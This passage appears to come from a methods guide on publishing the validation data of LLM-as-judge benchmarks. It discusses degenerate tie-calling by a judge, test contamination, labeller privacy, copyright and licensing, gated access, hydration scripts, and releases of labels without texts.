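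The test with identical answers needs no human labels, but a judge can pass it by calling nearly everything a tie. On 102 questions, Qwen2.5 32B never preferred one of two identical answers. With the stricter prompt, it also called a tie in a third of the comparisons between a better and a worse answer, and picked the better one only 59% of the time. Without labels showing which answer was better, this judge would have looked perfect. Usami and colleagues took those labels from an existing dataset, RewardBench 2, and collected no human labels of their own.

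A card or datasheet works well as the introduction to a data release. The builder can state in it what they believe about the judge, and readers can check those beliefs against the data.

### Reasons to hold data back

Published test questions can end up in the training data of later models, and a model learns more from a question with several graded answers than from the question alone. The builder can reduce the damage by taking the public validation set from questions that no longer count towards the leaderboard, provided the judge makes similar errors on these and on the questions that still count. Leaks can also make a judge look better than it is, because a future judge trained on the human labels will agree with them more closely than with labels on new answers. Usami and colleagues can't rule this out for their own judges, because RewardBench 2 is public.

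If the judge is public, withholding the bad answers it passed mostly hurts honest readers. Those answers show how to fool the judge, but a developer can already find such answers by running it on ones known to be wrong. The case for withholding data is stronger when the judge is secret, because publishing its written explanations may reveal the rubric.

Some benchmarks contain answers that could help someone do harm. The labels and verdicts for these answers are harmless by themselves, so the builder can publish them for every answer and restrict only the text of the dangerous answers.

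Individual labels can expose the people who gave them. The usual remedy is to replace names with codes. *JudgeProfile* (2026) prints the individual choices of seven people on 23 cases and gives each person the same code throughout, so readers can see whether someone's choices are unusual without learning who it is. Codes offer less protection if a paper thanks its three expert labellers by name, and comments in a person's own words can reveal more about their identity than labels do. Labellers should therefore know before they start what will be published. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, they learn what the data are for, that their individual labels will appear without their identity, and that they may withdraw. Withdrawal can't be complete once other people have downloaded the file.

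Copyright can prevent a builder from republishing exam questions, articles or answers from another dataset. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* releases its judge outputs and annotations under a licence that allows almost any use with credit, but the terms of the source benchmarks still apply. The owners of proprietary judges may also set conditions, and several forbid customers to use a model's outputs to train competing models. Publishing verdicts so that others can check them is a different activity, but a licence that allows every use may grant rights the builder does not have. The builder should read the terms that applied when the judge ran and repeat any restrictions in the release.

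### Releasing part of the data

Most of these objections concern only some of the data, and a builder can usually publish the rest.

If leaks are the main worry, the builder can withhold a random part of the validation set. If a new judge does much better on the public part than on the private one, it has probably trained on the public part. This check is weak for small sets. If a builder publishes 200 of 300 labelled answers and keeps 100, the difference between the two parts has a margin of error of about seven points for a judge with 90% agreement, so the check would detect only a large gap. Withholding data also leaves readers with less to work with, and they have to trust the builder's account of the private part.

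Gated access suits harmful or sensitive texts. Readers identify themselves and accept conditions before they can download the files, which keeps the texts out of ordinary web crawls and creates a record of who has them. But if the builder reviews each request, someone has to keep answering for as long as people use the benchmark, and if that person stops, new readers can't get the data. Automatically approving everyone who accepts the conditions avoids the wait for a reply but doesn't screen anyone.

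For copyrighted texts, the builder can publish identifiers and a hydration script, a small program that downloads each text from its original source and joins it to the labels. Researchers have long shared social-media posts this way. The method also suits validation sets built from another benchmark. Usami and colleagues identify the exact version of RewardBench 2 they used, so a reader with their list of items can find the original questions and answers. The script stops working if the source disappears. If the source changes, the labels may no longer fit the texts, so the release should include a hash of each text to let users detect changes. The script also can't recover anything that exists only on the builder's computer, such as the judge's explanations.

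The most restricted option is to publish labels and verdicts without any texts. Usami and colleagues do this for much of their work. Readers can recalculate the main study's statistics from its 1,224 recorded outcomes. But they can't reread the judges' replies, so they must trust that formatting marks were the only problem with Devstral's 211 rejected replies. They also can't run a new judge on the same texts or see why an earlier one erred.

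Even so, a file without texts supports the first four uses in the table at the start of this section, and few builders have a good reason to withhold it. The company files behind EnterpriseClawBench have to stay private, but the human and automated scores for its 48 checked outputs are only 96 numbers. Those scores would show whether the negative correlation on the 24 visual outputs comes from two or three unusual cases or from the whole set.
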